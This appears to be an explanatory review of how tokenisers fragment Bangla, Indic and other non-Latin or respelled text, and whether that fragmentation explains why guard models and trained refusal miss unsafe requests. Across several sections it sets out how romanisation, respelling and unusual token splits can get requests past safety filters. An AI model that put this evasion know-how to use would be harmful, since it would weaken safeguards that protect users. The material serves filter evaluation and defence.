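# Tokenisation fragmentation and the failure of safety filters in non-English scripts

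## Tokens, scripts and the three kinds of safety filter

Before a large language model processes text, a tokeniser, which is a fixed procedure with a fixed vocabulary, splits it into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a single byte. Many of the safety filters that developers place around these models also take tokens as input. Common English words usually stay whole, but words in other scripts or with unusual spellings are often split into many small pieces. This is called fragmentation.

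Safety filters also tend to do worse outside standard written English. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as classifiers missed many unsafe requests in Bangla script, and even more when the same requests were written in Latin letters. According to the fragmentation account, this happens because the tokeniser splits a harmful word into pieces, which hides it from the filter, while the guarded model (the one the filter protects) can still work out what the user wants. Whether this is right depends on how tokenisers split text, how computers store letters and what each filter takes as input.

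### How a tokeniser gets its pieces

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is one of the dominant tokenisation methods for large language models, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026). It began in 1994 as a method of data compression. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into subword units, so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data.

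The procedure splits each word in a training text into characters and adds a mark for the end of the word, written here as a dot (·). It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within words and merges the most common pair into one new symbol wherever that pair occurs. It then repeats the count and merge. Pairs never cross a word boundary. The designer chooses only the number of merges, and the size of the final vocabulary is the number of distinct symbols at the start plus the number of merges.

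The sample code that Sennrich and colleagues printed runs on a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Its first eight merges are these (where pairs tie, the code takes the one it met first):

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
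| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |

The tokeniser cuts new text by splitting each word into characters and applying the merges in the order it learned them. "Newest" becomes one token. "Lowest", which never occurs in the toy text, becomes two, "low" and "est·". If "newest" is misspelled as "newist", the merges that build "est" no longer apply, and the word becomes five tokens ("new", "i", "s", "t" and the end mark), though any English reader would still recognise it.

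A word gets this protection if it appears often enough in the training text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) explains that this text leans heavily towards well-resourced languages in Latin script, so Latin pieces fill most of the vocabulary and other scripts get few merges of their own.

WordPiece and Unigram are also widely used. Like BPE, WordPiece builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, but it chooses the pair that most raises the likelihood of the training text, and it splits a new word by repeatedly taking the longest match from the left, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes the pieces whose loss least reduces the likelihood of the training text, as *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) briefly explains. SentencePiece, often mentioned alongside them,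 is a software library that implements BPE and Unigram, as *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) points out. The algorithms can split the same word differently, so a result about fragmentation under one tokeniser may not hold under another.

### Code points and bytes

Computers store text as bytes. Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, and UTF-8, by far the most common encoding on the web, turns each code point into one to four bytes. A plain Latin letter takes one byte. A code point in Bengali script or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three. For example, the Devanagari letter न is the byte sequence E0 A4 A8 (Shravan, 2026, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*).

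A written character can also span several code points. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Bengali word *chandra*, "moon". A reader sees its *ndra* as one character, but it consists of three consonants and two joining signs, which take up five code points and therefore fifteen bytes.

Many current tokenisers run BPE on bytes instead of characters. They start from the 256 possible byte values, so no input falls outside the vocabulary. But the three bytes of an Indic letter become one token only if the training text contained enough of that script for the right merges to form. Without those merges, as Shravan notes, every letter takes three tokens.

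Partial merging can produce tokens that begin or end in the middle of a character. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) show in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that an OpenAI vocabulary splits the first word of the Rigveda, which is nine code points long, into twelve tokens. The first token holds two of the first letter's three bytes, and the second holds the remaining byte. A later token contains a complete joining sign and the first two bytes of the next letter. Only two of the twelve tokens are complete characters, and both are vowel signs.

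Other tokenisers use byte fallback, which means they keep whole characters and longer pieces in the vocabulary and use single-byte tokens only for anything else. Firestone and colleagues list OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen family and Llama 3 as byte-level, and Llama 1 and 2, the early Mistral models and the first three generations of Gemma as byte-fallback. For a script that the vocabulary barely covers, both designs produce similar runs of bytes.

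Some older models, such as Google's encoder Multilingual BERT, instead replace a word they cannot represent with a marker for "unknown". Pramod (2026) notes in *Efficiency Measured in English* that bytes take more tokens but preserve the information, whereas the marker permanently destroys it. A safety filter that receives bytes could in principle learn to recognise a harmful word from them, but no amount of training can teach it to recognise a word it receives only as "unknown".

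### The ways people write

Bangla, which roughly 250 million people speak, shows how many shapes one sentence can take. Here is "I will go to the market tomorrow":

| Written form | Sentence | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | আমি কাল বাজারে যাব | 48 |
| Romanised (in Latin letters) | ami kal bajare jabo | 19 |
| Code-mixed (here with English) | আমি কাল market-এ যাব | 40 |
| Respelled by sound | aami kaal bazare jabo | 21 |

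A Bangla speaker who knows both scripts and a little English can read all four, but a tokeniser receives four different strings and may split the word for "market" quite differently in each.

The boundaries between these forms are loose. Writers often type code-mixed Bangla entirely in Latin letters ("ami kal market e jabo"), and since everyday romanised Bangla has no agreed spelling, it is hard to say where romanisation stops and respelling starts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) uses six forms, including noisy spelling and regional dialect. English words are also respelled. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) describes spelling by sound as common in text messages and online chat, particularly where English is not the main language.

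Most of this writing is ordinary use. People romanise because it suits their keyboard or their friends, and they mix languages because that is how they talk. Kabir and colleagues point out that a change of written form can get an unsafe request past a filter whether the writer is an attacker or somebody typing as usual. Treating romanised text or strange spelling as suspicious in itself is therefore a poor defence. It would block many harmless requests (over-refusal), and the people affected would be the speakers whom the filter already serves worst.

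Evaluators should also check that their test data contains the kind of writing it is supposed to contain. Pramod examined an Indic sentiment corpus of 131,044 sentences that other researchers routinely describe as rich in code-mixed and romanised text. She found code-mixing in 345 sentences (0.3%). The corpus was machine-translated parallel text. A filter could pass a test on such data without processing a single sentence written the way its users type.

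### What each filter reads

A pattern filter matches characters directly, without a subword tokeniser. In its simplest form, it checks whether a request contains any word on a list. A romanised or respelled word gets past the filter because the new string is not on the list. This is a failure of the filter, but tokenisation does not cause it.

Character patterns can tolerate misspellings much better than a list can. The filter that Hassan and Hossain built looks at overlapping runs of three to six characters, along with single words and word pairs. The three-character runs in "market" are "mar", "ark", "rke" and "ket". The misspelling "markit" still contains the first two, so some of the evidence remains. The filter also adds modified versions of the request to the original, for instance with invisible characters removed or with Bangla equivalents supplied for common romanised words. A simple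 statistical classifier then estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. The filter refuses the request if that probability is 0.43 or above, holds it for review if the classifier's confidence in its label is too low, and otherwise passes it to the guarded model. Because the filter uses a trained classifier, it could equally be grouped with guard models, but the fragmentation account concerns a filter's input, which here consists of characters and whole words.

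"Guard model" usually means a separate neural classifier, with its own tokeniser, that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. When it screens requests, it does so before the guarded model generates anything. Kabir and colleagues tested three existing guard models, Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and IndicGuard. They also trained a new one, BanglaShield, on top of MuRIL, an encoder with a vocabulary built for Indian languages.

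A guard and the model it protects can have different tokenisers, which may split the same text very differently. Pramod ran identical Kannada text through several tokenisers and got 1.75 tokens per word from MuRIL's and 22.60 from that of TinyLlama, a small open model. If MuRIL were the guard and TinyLlama the guarded model, the guard would receive nearly whole words and the guarded model would receive mostly raw bytes. If the roles were swapped, the guard would receive the fragmented text. Testing whether fragmentation explains a guard's miss therefore requires counting tokens with the guard's tokeniser.

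In trained refusal, developers train the guarded model itself to decline harmful requests, so no separate filter reads the text. Comprehension and refusal both start from the same tokens. This makes the fragmentation account harder to defend than it first looks, because it has to explain why pieces good enough for the model to understand a request are not good enough for it to refuse. Aswal and Jaiswal propose a mismatch between two phases of training. Pre-training, the long first phase, uses huge quantities of text that include plenty of informal spelling. Safety training comes later and mostly uses standard spelling. A model could therefore learn to read a respelled word without learning to refuse harmful requests that use it.

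### The fragmentation account in four premises

Aswal and Jaiswal state the account in a strong form. On their diagnosis, respelling by sound breaks the tokens that matter for safety into harmless-looking pieces, the safety mechanism gives those pieces little weight, and the model goes on understanding the request. They call tokenisation the root cause. Laid out as an argument, the account needs four premises:

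1. The filter's tokeniser splits the harmful word in an unusual way.
2. The filter relied on the unsplit form of that word to recognise the harm.
3. The guarded model still understands the request.
4. The split causes the miss, and not some other change that came with it.

Premise 1 is easy to check, since anyone with the tokeniser can run it. But a split is "unusual" only if it differs from the forms in the filter's training data, and a high token count alone does not show that. A Bangla word may take far more tokens than its English counterpart and still be split exactly as it was throughout the training data.

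Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because a filter can use the rest of the sentence and may also put the word back together. Mehta and colleagues report that language models do something like this internally. In their example, the name "Layla" enters as "L", "ay" and "la", and the researchers could recover "Lay" from the model's first layer and the full name from the fifth. This supports premise 3, because it shows how a model can understand a word it received in pieces. But it also counts against premise 2, because a guard model might rebuild the harmful word in the same way. A defender of the account has to explain why rebuilding the word helps a model understand it but doesn't help a filter detect it.

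Premise 3 separates a dangerous miss from mere confusion, and it does not hold for every model. Kabir and colleagues found two models that seldom complied with harmful requests in romanised Bangla but also handled merely offensive prompts badly. They suspect that these models did not understand the text at all. If a filter misses a harmful request to such a model, the filter has still made an error, but the user gains little from it.

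Premise 4 contains the causal claim, and it is the easiest premise to take for granted. Romanising the sentence about the market changes the script, cuts the byte count from 48 to 19, replaces the letters with ones found mostly in English in the filter's training data, and produces a style of writing that may be scarce in its safety training. Any of these changes could cause a miss on its own. A filter trained on very little safety-labelled romanised Bangla might miss a harmful word even when the word is a single token. To support premise 4, an experiment has to change how the text is split into tokens while keeping the rest of the request as constant as possible.

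## How much more some scripts are split, and what the count leaves out

Researchers have counted tokens in more than a hundred languages, mostly because AI companies charge by the token. Their counts are relevant to the first premise of the fragmentation account, but that premise requires text to be split in an unusual way, not just into many tokens.

### Three measures

Three measures are in common use, and the earlier sentence about going to the market illustrates how they differ. The version in Bangla script has 4 words, 15 code points and 48 bytes, and the English version has 7 words and 32 bytes. Suppose a tokeniser gives each Bengali code point its own token, attaches each space to the letter after it, and keeps every English word whole.

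| Measure | Formula | Bangla | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words | 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1 |
| Token ratio | tokens ÷ tokens in the English translation | 15 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.1 | 1 |
| Bytes per token | UTF-8 bytes ÷ tokens | 48 ÷ 15 = 3.2 | 32 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.6 |

Bangla has 3.75 times the fertility (tokens per word) of English here, but the sentence takes only 2.1 times as many tokens because it has four words where English has seven. Published figures use both ratios. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divides one language's fertility by another's and treats the result as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning, which is correct only if both languages use the same number of words. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measure the extra tokens directly by dividing the token counts of translated sentences.

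Fertility also depends on what counts as a word. Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Burmese put no spaces between words, so tokens per space-separated word is undefined for them, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) notes. Somide instead uses Unicode's segmentation rules to identify words, but warns that they work poorly for Ethiopic script.

Bytes per token can be calculated without dividing text into words, but it understates fragmentation in scripts whose letters take three bytes each. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3's tokeniser on FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated parallel sentences. Nepali and English average nearly the same number of bytes per token, 4.84 and 4.90, but that is fewer than two letters in Devanagari and nearly five in Latin script. Nepali's fertility, or tokens per word, is 3.76, compared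 with 1.24 for English.

A tokeniser can also achieve a low token count by losing text. According to the same paper, the tokeniser for NLLB-200, a translation model, deletes 0.20% of the characters in the Nepali sample, which lowers its count. A tokeniser that replaces a whole word with an "unknown" marker uses one token, the same as if it had kept the word as a single token.

### Which languages come off worst

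Mehta and colleagues ran the tokeniser of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on 111 languages in SIB200, a parallel corpus built from FLORES. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters, and Hindi takes over four times as many. A language's script predicted this ratio better than the amount of data available for the language did. Official support was not a reliable guide either. Qwen3 supports Odia and Burmese but not Amharic and Māori, yet its tokeniser splits Odia and Burmese into smaller pieces.

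Arimbur and colleagues compared nine tokenisers on the 25 combinations of Indian language and script in FLORES-200. These are some of their token ratios:

| Language (script) | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 5.04 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
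| Tamil (Tamil) | 7.63 | 6.11 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 3.16 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 9.73 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 8.93 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's tokenisers improved greatly on Hindi and Bengali but got slightly worse on Santali. Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser, known as Tekken, needs about twice as many tokens for Bengali as for English, but almost thirteen times as many for Odia, a closely related language. Shravan's figures imply about 18 tokens per Odia word on the same tokeniser. Good coverage of one Indian script therefore doesn't imply good coverage of another. The tokeniser for Sarvam-30B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, is the most even across languages of the nine compared. Mizo is written in Latin letters but still needs about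 1.9 times as many tokens as English on every tokeniser, so sharing a script with English isn't enough to match its token count.

The ratios also depend on the English token count in the denominator, so a tokeniser that uses more tokens for English gets lower ratios for other languages. Sarvam-1, an earlier model from the same company, needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text, which makes its ratios for Indian languages look better than they should.

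Bhowmik and colleagues measured how four vocabularies, which between them serve ten open models, split Bengali. Under three of the four, the average Bengali token covers 2.2 to 2.6 bytes, less than the three bytes of a single code point. Under the fourth, Tekken, it covers 4.4. Fertility ranges from 4.0 under Tekken to 7.9 under Llama 3's vocabulary, although the two vocabularies are almost the same size (131,000 and 128,000 entries), so a vocabulary's contents evidently matter more than its size.

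Figures for other parts of the world are patchier. On an updated version of FLORES, Somide found that GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses, splits the average Amharic word into 8.97 tokens and the average English word into 1.22, a fertility ratio of 7.4. With the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 4, the ratio falls to 2.5. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the token ratio for the same text is probably lower with both tokenisers. For N'Ko, a West African script, the fertility ratio stays near 9 with both.

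*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports ratios for Arabic of 1.44 on GPT-4o's tokeniser, 1.70 on Qwen2.5's and 3.86 on Mistral-7B's. Its corpus is 120 short texts about debugging Python, and the Arabic versions are machine translations that were only lightly checked. Chinese varies even more across tokenisers. In *TokSuite*'s comparison (2025), also on FLORES-200, it takes from 0.93 to 4.99 times as many tokens as English, so a claim about how heavily Chinese is fragmented needs to name the tokeniser.

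### Romanisation can lower the count or raise it

Roy and colleagues kept Python's error names in English, as Bengali-speaking programmers do, which lowered the Bengali token count. On GPT-4o's tokeniser, the mean ratio was 1.50 for all long tutoring texts and 1.79 for those written at least three-quarters in Bengali letters.

Romanisation replaces all the letters and can raise or lower the token count. Arimbur and colleagues used Dakshina, a dataset in which native speakers of 12 South Asian languages romanised about 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language. The figures below are the token count of the romanised string divided by that of the same string in native script, so a figure below 1 means romanisation lowers the count.

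| Tokeniser | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.30 |

Writing Bengali in Latin letters instead of Bengali script cuts the token count by about two-thirds on the older cl100k_base and on Qwen2.5, but increases it on Sarvam's tokenisers. For Urdu, Latin letters reduce the count on Sarvam-1, because it covers the Arabic script so poorly that almost any other way of writing takes fewer tokens.

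Most of this reversal comes from differences in how the tokenisers handle native script. On a sample of romanised Hindi social media posts, every tokeniser except Sarvam-1 needs between 1.37 and 1.64 tokens per word, while the ratios for Hindi in Devanagari run from 1.31 to 4.78 on the same tokenisers. Sarvam-30B has the lowest romanised count, and its ratio in the table is above 1 only because it handles Devanagari even better. A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove that a tokeniser splits romanised text badly.

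The gap can be wider than in Dakshina. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) extended a vocabulary with pieces for eight Indian languages. With their tokeniser, romanised text takes on average 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script, and 2.58 times as many for Tamil. But they romanised the text by machine with ITRANS, a fixed transliteration scheme that few people use when writing to friends. Dakshina's strings aren't typical of such messages either, because they are careful, formal writing. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect on real messages, separately for each tokeniser and script.

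A higher token count can't be the whole explanation for why filters miss harmful words. If it were, romanisation should help a filter that runs on a tokeniser like Qwen2.5's, because it lowers the count. In tests by Kabir and colleagues, PolyGuard, a guard built on a Qwen model, caught fewer unsafe requests once they were romanised.

### Habitual and unfamiliar splits

A high count can come from two quite different situations. Tokenisers are deterministic, so in a language that separates its words with spaces, a word in its usual spelling comes out the same way nearly every time. The Odia word for "market" may take many tokens under Tekken, but they are the same tokens in the same order in every text that contains the word. This is habitual fragmentation. If somebody types "markit", the tokeniser produces a sequence that may hardly occur in the training data, even though the reader knows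 the word perfectly well. This is unfamiliar fragmentation. (The line is less clean in Thai or Chinese, where a tokeniser may cut a word differently depending on its neighbours.)

A trained filter learns from labelled examples which token sequences are associated with harm. If a harmful word appeared in those examples as nine tokens, it will appear as the same nine in a new request, so what the filter learned still applies. A long sequence may be harder to learn than a single token, but it can be learned. With an unfamiliar sequence, the filter may have no way to apply what it learned about the word's usual form, unless it can rebuild the word from the tokens.

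Bhowmik and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that models handle routine fragmentation reasonably well. Across ten models and nine test sets, higher fertility was associated with slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.23). They do not attribute this to tokenisation, because the ten models use only four vocabularies and fertility varies with model family and task.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the languages that tokenisers split most also tend to have the least text on the web. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measured the direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. A language's fertility correlated at −0.76 with the strength of this direction and at −0.88 with its similarity to the English one. After the researchers controlled for each language's share of web text, fertility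 no longer predicted the direction's strength, but it still predicted its similarity to English, though less strongly.

For unfamiliar fragmentation there is a cleaner test, because the same string can usually be cut in many ways from the same vocabulary. "Time" might be one token, or "t" and "ime", or four single letters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, left the text exactly as it was and fed three models splits that their tokenisers would not normally produce. They averaged the results over 27 languages and six question-answering tasks:

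| Model | Drop with random splits | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits usually contain more tokens than the normal one, so the extra length could have caused the loss. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test on one of the six tasks, using only splits within 5% of the normal length. Most of the loss remained, so it came mainly from the models receiving the wrong pieces, not more of them.

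The effect has limits. For English, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, kept up to 93.4% of their performance under random splits and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. In Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, larger Qwen3 models lost somewhat less than smaller ones. A strong guard model might therefore handle an unusual split well, at least in English. Neither paper measured the detection of harmful requests, so it is unclear whether a model that can still answer a quiz question would also still recognise a threat.

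Habitual fragmentation also does harm. Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with higher fertility suffer more from unfamiliar splits. They had to leave Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already cuts them almost into single characters, so there was hardly any other way to split them. Heavy splitting also fills a model's input limit faster. By Somide's estimate, 128,000 tokens hold about 105,000 words of English under GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 14,000 of Amharic. A guard with a short limit could miss the end of a long request for that reason alone.

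Familiarity also depends on which training data we consider. The tokens for an ordinary Bengali word may be common in the training data of the model a guard is built on but almost absent from the guard's safety examples, and a better tokeniser would not supply those examples.

### One word in a long request

Averages can also hide how a single word is split, and a filter's decision may depend on that word. A 20-word English request that becomes 25 tokens has a fertility of 1.25. If a respelling splits the one harmful word into four tokens instead of one, the total rises to 28 and the fertility to 1.40. The average alone would not reveal this change, because GPT-4o's tokeniser produces a difference nearly as large between two kinds of ordinary English, with 1.23 tokens per word on FLORES and 1.36 on translated social media posts.

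*Beyond Fertility* (2025) proposes instead reporting the percentage of words in a fixed list that the tokeniser keeps as single tokens. Two tokenisers with a fertility of 2 can score very differently on this measure. One might split every word in two and score 0%, while the other keeps half the words whole, splits the rest into three, and scores 50%. An evaluator could build the list from the words a particular filter most needs to recognise, but the score still wouldn't distinguish splits that were common in the filter's training data from those that were rare.

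Token counts also leave out where the cuts fall. On a list of Hindi words, Sarvam-1's and GPT-4o's tokenisers make almost the same number of tokens per word (3.25 and 3.37). But Arimbur and colleagues found that 29% of Sarvam-1's cuts fell on boundaries between meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's. A filter plausibly gets more information from a harmful word's stem when it is in one piece than when it is split.

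Pooling languages can reverse a result. *TokEval* (2026) compared tokenisers by how well models trained with them predict text. Among the 31 languages in the training data, higher fertility went with worse prediction, but among all the languages in FLORES, including those the models had never trained on, it went with better prediction.

For a particular miss, the useful evidence is how the guard's own tokeniser splits the harmful word in each written form, and how often each resulting token sequence occurs in the guard's safety training data. The splits take seconds to obtain when the tokeniser is public, but an outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for the frequencies.

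## Why splitting a word can hide it from a filter

Splitting a word into several tokens can hide it only from a filter that takes tokens as input. Word lists and character patterns work on the text itself, so when a filter misses a word, an evaluator should check what input the filter received before attributing the miss to the tokeniser.

### Matching characters and matching token numbers

A word list that contains "market" misses "markit" because the spelling differs. It would miss it even if the guarded model's tokeniser kept "markit" whole, so fragmentation does not cause this failure and a better tokeniser would not fix it. A longer list or looser patterns might fix it.

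A filter can also hold a list of token numbers. Each token in a vocabulary has a number, and a model receives text as a sequence of these numbers. Suppose "market" is number 812, "mark" is 55 and "et" is 90. A filter that searches for 812 will miss the word when it is split into 55 and 90, even though the letters are the same. Ordinary typing can cause a similar problem. *TokSuite* points out that many tokenisers have one token for "hello" with a space before it and another for "hello" without one. Developers can avoid the problem by turning the tokens back into text before matching, which makes the filter a word list again.

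| Filter | Same characters, cut differently | Different spelling or script |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Still matches | Misses |
| List of token numbers | Misses | Misses |
| Guard model or trained refusal | May miss | May miss |

The last row is hard to interpret because a new spelling changes both the letters and the cut, so if a guard model misses the word, we cannot tell which change was responsible. The case in the middle column would settle this, but it seldom arises in ordinary use, because people type characters into a chat window and the tokeniser cuts them in its usual way. Ghosh and Jyothi mention one everyday exception, which occurs when developers prune a model's vocabulary or fit a new tokeniser to the model after pre-training. Words the model learned as one sequence of tokens then arrive as another.

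### A toy classifier

The simplest trained filter gives each token a weight. It adds up the weights of the tokens in a message, adds a fixed number called the bias, and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Suppose such a filter has a bias of −2 and flags a message as being about markets when *p* is above 0.5. Its training data contained "market" many times as a single token, and that token received a weight of +5. The tokeniser cuts "markit" into "mar", "ki" and "t", which have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

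| Message contains | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No informative token | −2 | 0.12 |
| "market" as one token | −2 + 5 = 3 | 0.95 |
| "mar", "ki", "t" | −2 + 0.6 = −1.4 | 0.20 |

The three pieces leave the filter scarcely more suspicious than an empty message would.

Suppose the developer then adds labelled examples of "markit", and training raises each piece's weight to about 1.67. The total is 3 again and the probability returns to 0.95. The word is still in three pieces, so splitting alone cannot have caused the miss. It also happened because training had not yet linked the pieces to the target word. Routine splitting is therefore less of a threat to a trained filter than a high token count suggests.

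The toy filter can also fail in the opposite direction. If it had been trained only on the three-piece form, it would have no weight on the single token and would give "market" a probability of 0.12. A change that lowers the token count, as romanising Bengali does on Qwen2.5's tokeniser, can therefore hide a word too.

Retraining can make the filter block harmless messages, because harmless words contain the same pieces. With weights of 1.67, a message containing one of the three pieces gets a probability of 0.42, and a message containing two gets 0.79. If the tokeniser cuts "marble" into "mar" and "ble", and "kitten" into "ki" and "tten", the filter now blocks a message about a kitten on a marble floor. Lower weights help a little. At 0.9 each, all three pieces give 0.67 and any two give 0.45, which are on the correct sides of the threshold but close to it. A filter that only adds up weights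 cannot take into account whether the three pieces are next to each other and in the right order.

Some evidence from real models suggests that familiarity matters more than the number of pieces. *TokSuite* compares fourteen language models that have the same architecture, training data sources and starting values but different tokenisers. It tested them on simple questions in five languages, then altered the text with changes such as typos, other scripts and missing accents. The model with ByT5's tokeniser, which splits everything into single bytes and so has the highest fertility in every language, lost 22% of its accuracy on average, a smaller loss than nine of the others had. A typo changes only a byte or two of its input. The most robust model lost 17% and used TokenMonster, which has a small English-only vocabulary. A possible explanation in *TokSuite* is that TokenMonster gives a word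 much the same tokens whether or not the word has a capital letter or a space in front. Fertility did not explain the ranking, although these are small models answering quiz questions, and most of the fourteen are within a few points of each other.

### What the pieces bring with them

The toy example gave the pieces small positive weights, but a real model has learned about each piece from the other places it occurs. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows how the WordPiece tokeniser of BERT, an early Google encoder, split misspelled words in a film review. "Rathee", for "rather", became "rat" and "hee", which gives a classifier evidence about a different word, "rat". "Natuee", for "nature", became "nat", "ue" and "e".

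Other pieces carry almost no information. BPE keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges in the vocabulary, even those it nearly always merges further. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token but produces the piece "sembly" when misspelled with an extra "s". Since the correct spelling never produces that piece, it rarely appears in training, and a model has little chance to learn what it means.

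*Adv-BERT* (2020) measured how much a single typo reduces the accuracy of a BERT classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 92.9% on clean text to 69.0% when the typo was in the word that most influenced the output, 86.1% when it was in a random word, and 91.7% when it was in the least influential word. The classifier evidently relied on a few words, as the toy does. But the typos changed the letters as well as the tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss came from the splitting.

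*Noisy Text Data* offers a hint that splitting a misspelled word may even help the classifier. It also tested BERT on text split only at spaces, which kept each misspelled word whole, and performance was worse than when WordPiece broke the words into fragments. The comparison favours WordPiece because BERT had learned WordPiece's vocabulary in pre-training, but that advantage is itself an effect of familiarity.

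### Putting the word back together

Nearly all current language models and most guard models are transformers, a kind of neural network that does more than add up its tokens. Its early layers can rebuild a word's representation from the pieces, as in the earlier "Layla" example. Researchers call this detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

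*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) describes how a model combines the pieces of a split word in two steps. An attention layer carries information from the earlier pieces to the position of the last one, and a feed-forward layer then combines it with the last piece's own representation. In the twelve models studied, this took between one and ten layers, and five or fewer in most of them. To the extent that a filter can do the same, the toy example overstates the danger.

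The rebuilding often fails. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the full word could usually be recovered from the last piece after three to five layers, but for 23% of multi-token words it never could. Busigin and Pinter took English words that Llama 2's tokeniser keeps whole, cut them in two by hand, and compared the model's late-layer representation of the last piece with that of the whole word, using a similarity score where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction.

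| Word | Cut | Similarity to the whole word |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |
| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |

The two words in each pair share a piece, but only one survives being split. A similarity of 0.5 is low, because the failed words had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the other word in their pair. The model's predictions followed the same pattern. Among the fifth of words with the highest similarity, its top prediction for the next token after the split word matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

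A model can fail to recognise a split word even when the split keeps the stem whole. The model recognised "advanced" when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", but not when it was split into "advance" and "d". In the second case it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". A guard that uses every position in the text, not only the last piece, could still make use of "advance". This evidence comes from English words that the tokeniser would normally leave whole, so it doesn't show how well the same process works for a respelled word or one in Bengali script.

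Partial rebuilding is most dangerous for words that the filter has only weakly learned to associate with harm. If the toy filter rebuilds half of each word's signal, a word with a weight of 5 contributes 2.5, and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.62, which is still above the threshold. For a word with a weight of 3, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38, and the filter misses it. A small safety dataset leaves a filter with more of these weakly learned words, because many harmful words occur in it only a few times.

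### Untidy text in pre-training, tidy text in safety training

A model may rebuild a harmful word well enough to act on the request, yet fail to refuse it. Aswal and Jaiswal propose that this happens because the model learned to understand from one body of text and to refuse from another.

Suppose, for illustration, that a word occurs a million times in the pre-training data and 1% of those occurrences are misspelled. The model then has 10,000 examples from which to learn that the misspellings mean the same thing as the word. If the safety data contain the word only 20 times, with the same rate of misspelling, the chance that all 20 are spelled correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Safety examples written by professional annotators or other models are probably tidier than web text, which would make the chance higher. The same argument applies to a separate guard model, which usually starts as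 a pre-trained model and then trains on a much smaller set of labelled requests.

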